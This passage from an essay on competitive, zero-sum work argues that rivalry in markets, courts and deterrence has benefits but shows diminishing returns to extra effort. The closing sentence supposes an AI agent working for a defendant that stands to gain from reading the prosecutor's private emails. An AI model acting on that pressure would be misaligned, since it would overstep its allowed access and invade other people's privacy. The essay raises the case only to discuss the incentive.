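Turner says that much of his own career has been zero-sum work, that some of it is admirable, and that a society with competing ideas and brands is better than one without them. He does not want lawyers, traders and campaigners to stop what they are doing.

Rivalry often produces benefits that neither side is aiming for. Companies that try to take each other's customers invent better products. Traders who bet against each other move prices closer to what shares are worth, which helps other people decide where to invest. In court, each side looks for evidence the other would rather leave out, so the judge learns more than either would have volunteered. An army that never fights may have prevented an invasion. These benefits can be very large, as the estimate for medical research suggests, and a rule that discouraged all competitive work would lose them.

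This is a good reply to anyone who counts all rivalrous work as waste, but a less convincing defence of ever more effort. Suppose a court reaches the right verdict 85 per cent of the time when each side spends ten hours on research, and 87 per cent when each spends 100. The first ten hours are well worth spending, but the other 90 may not be. Similarly, share prices that adjust within a day are far more useful than ones that take a month, but gaining the last microsecond in a trading race helps almost nobody except the winner.

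Deterrence has a similar limit. If two hostile states both double their forces, neither may be any safer, although a state that halved its forces alone could invite an attack. Innovation is probably the exception, because a second discovery doesn't cancel the first. Drug companies can therefore compete usefully at a level of effort that would be wasteful in a lawsuit over an invoice.

A contest's value to society also doesn't reduce the pressure it puts on an agent. An AI agent working for an innocent defendant has as much to gain from reading the prosecutor's private emails as one working for a guilty defendant.
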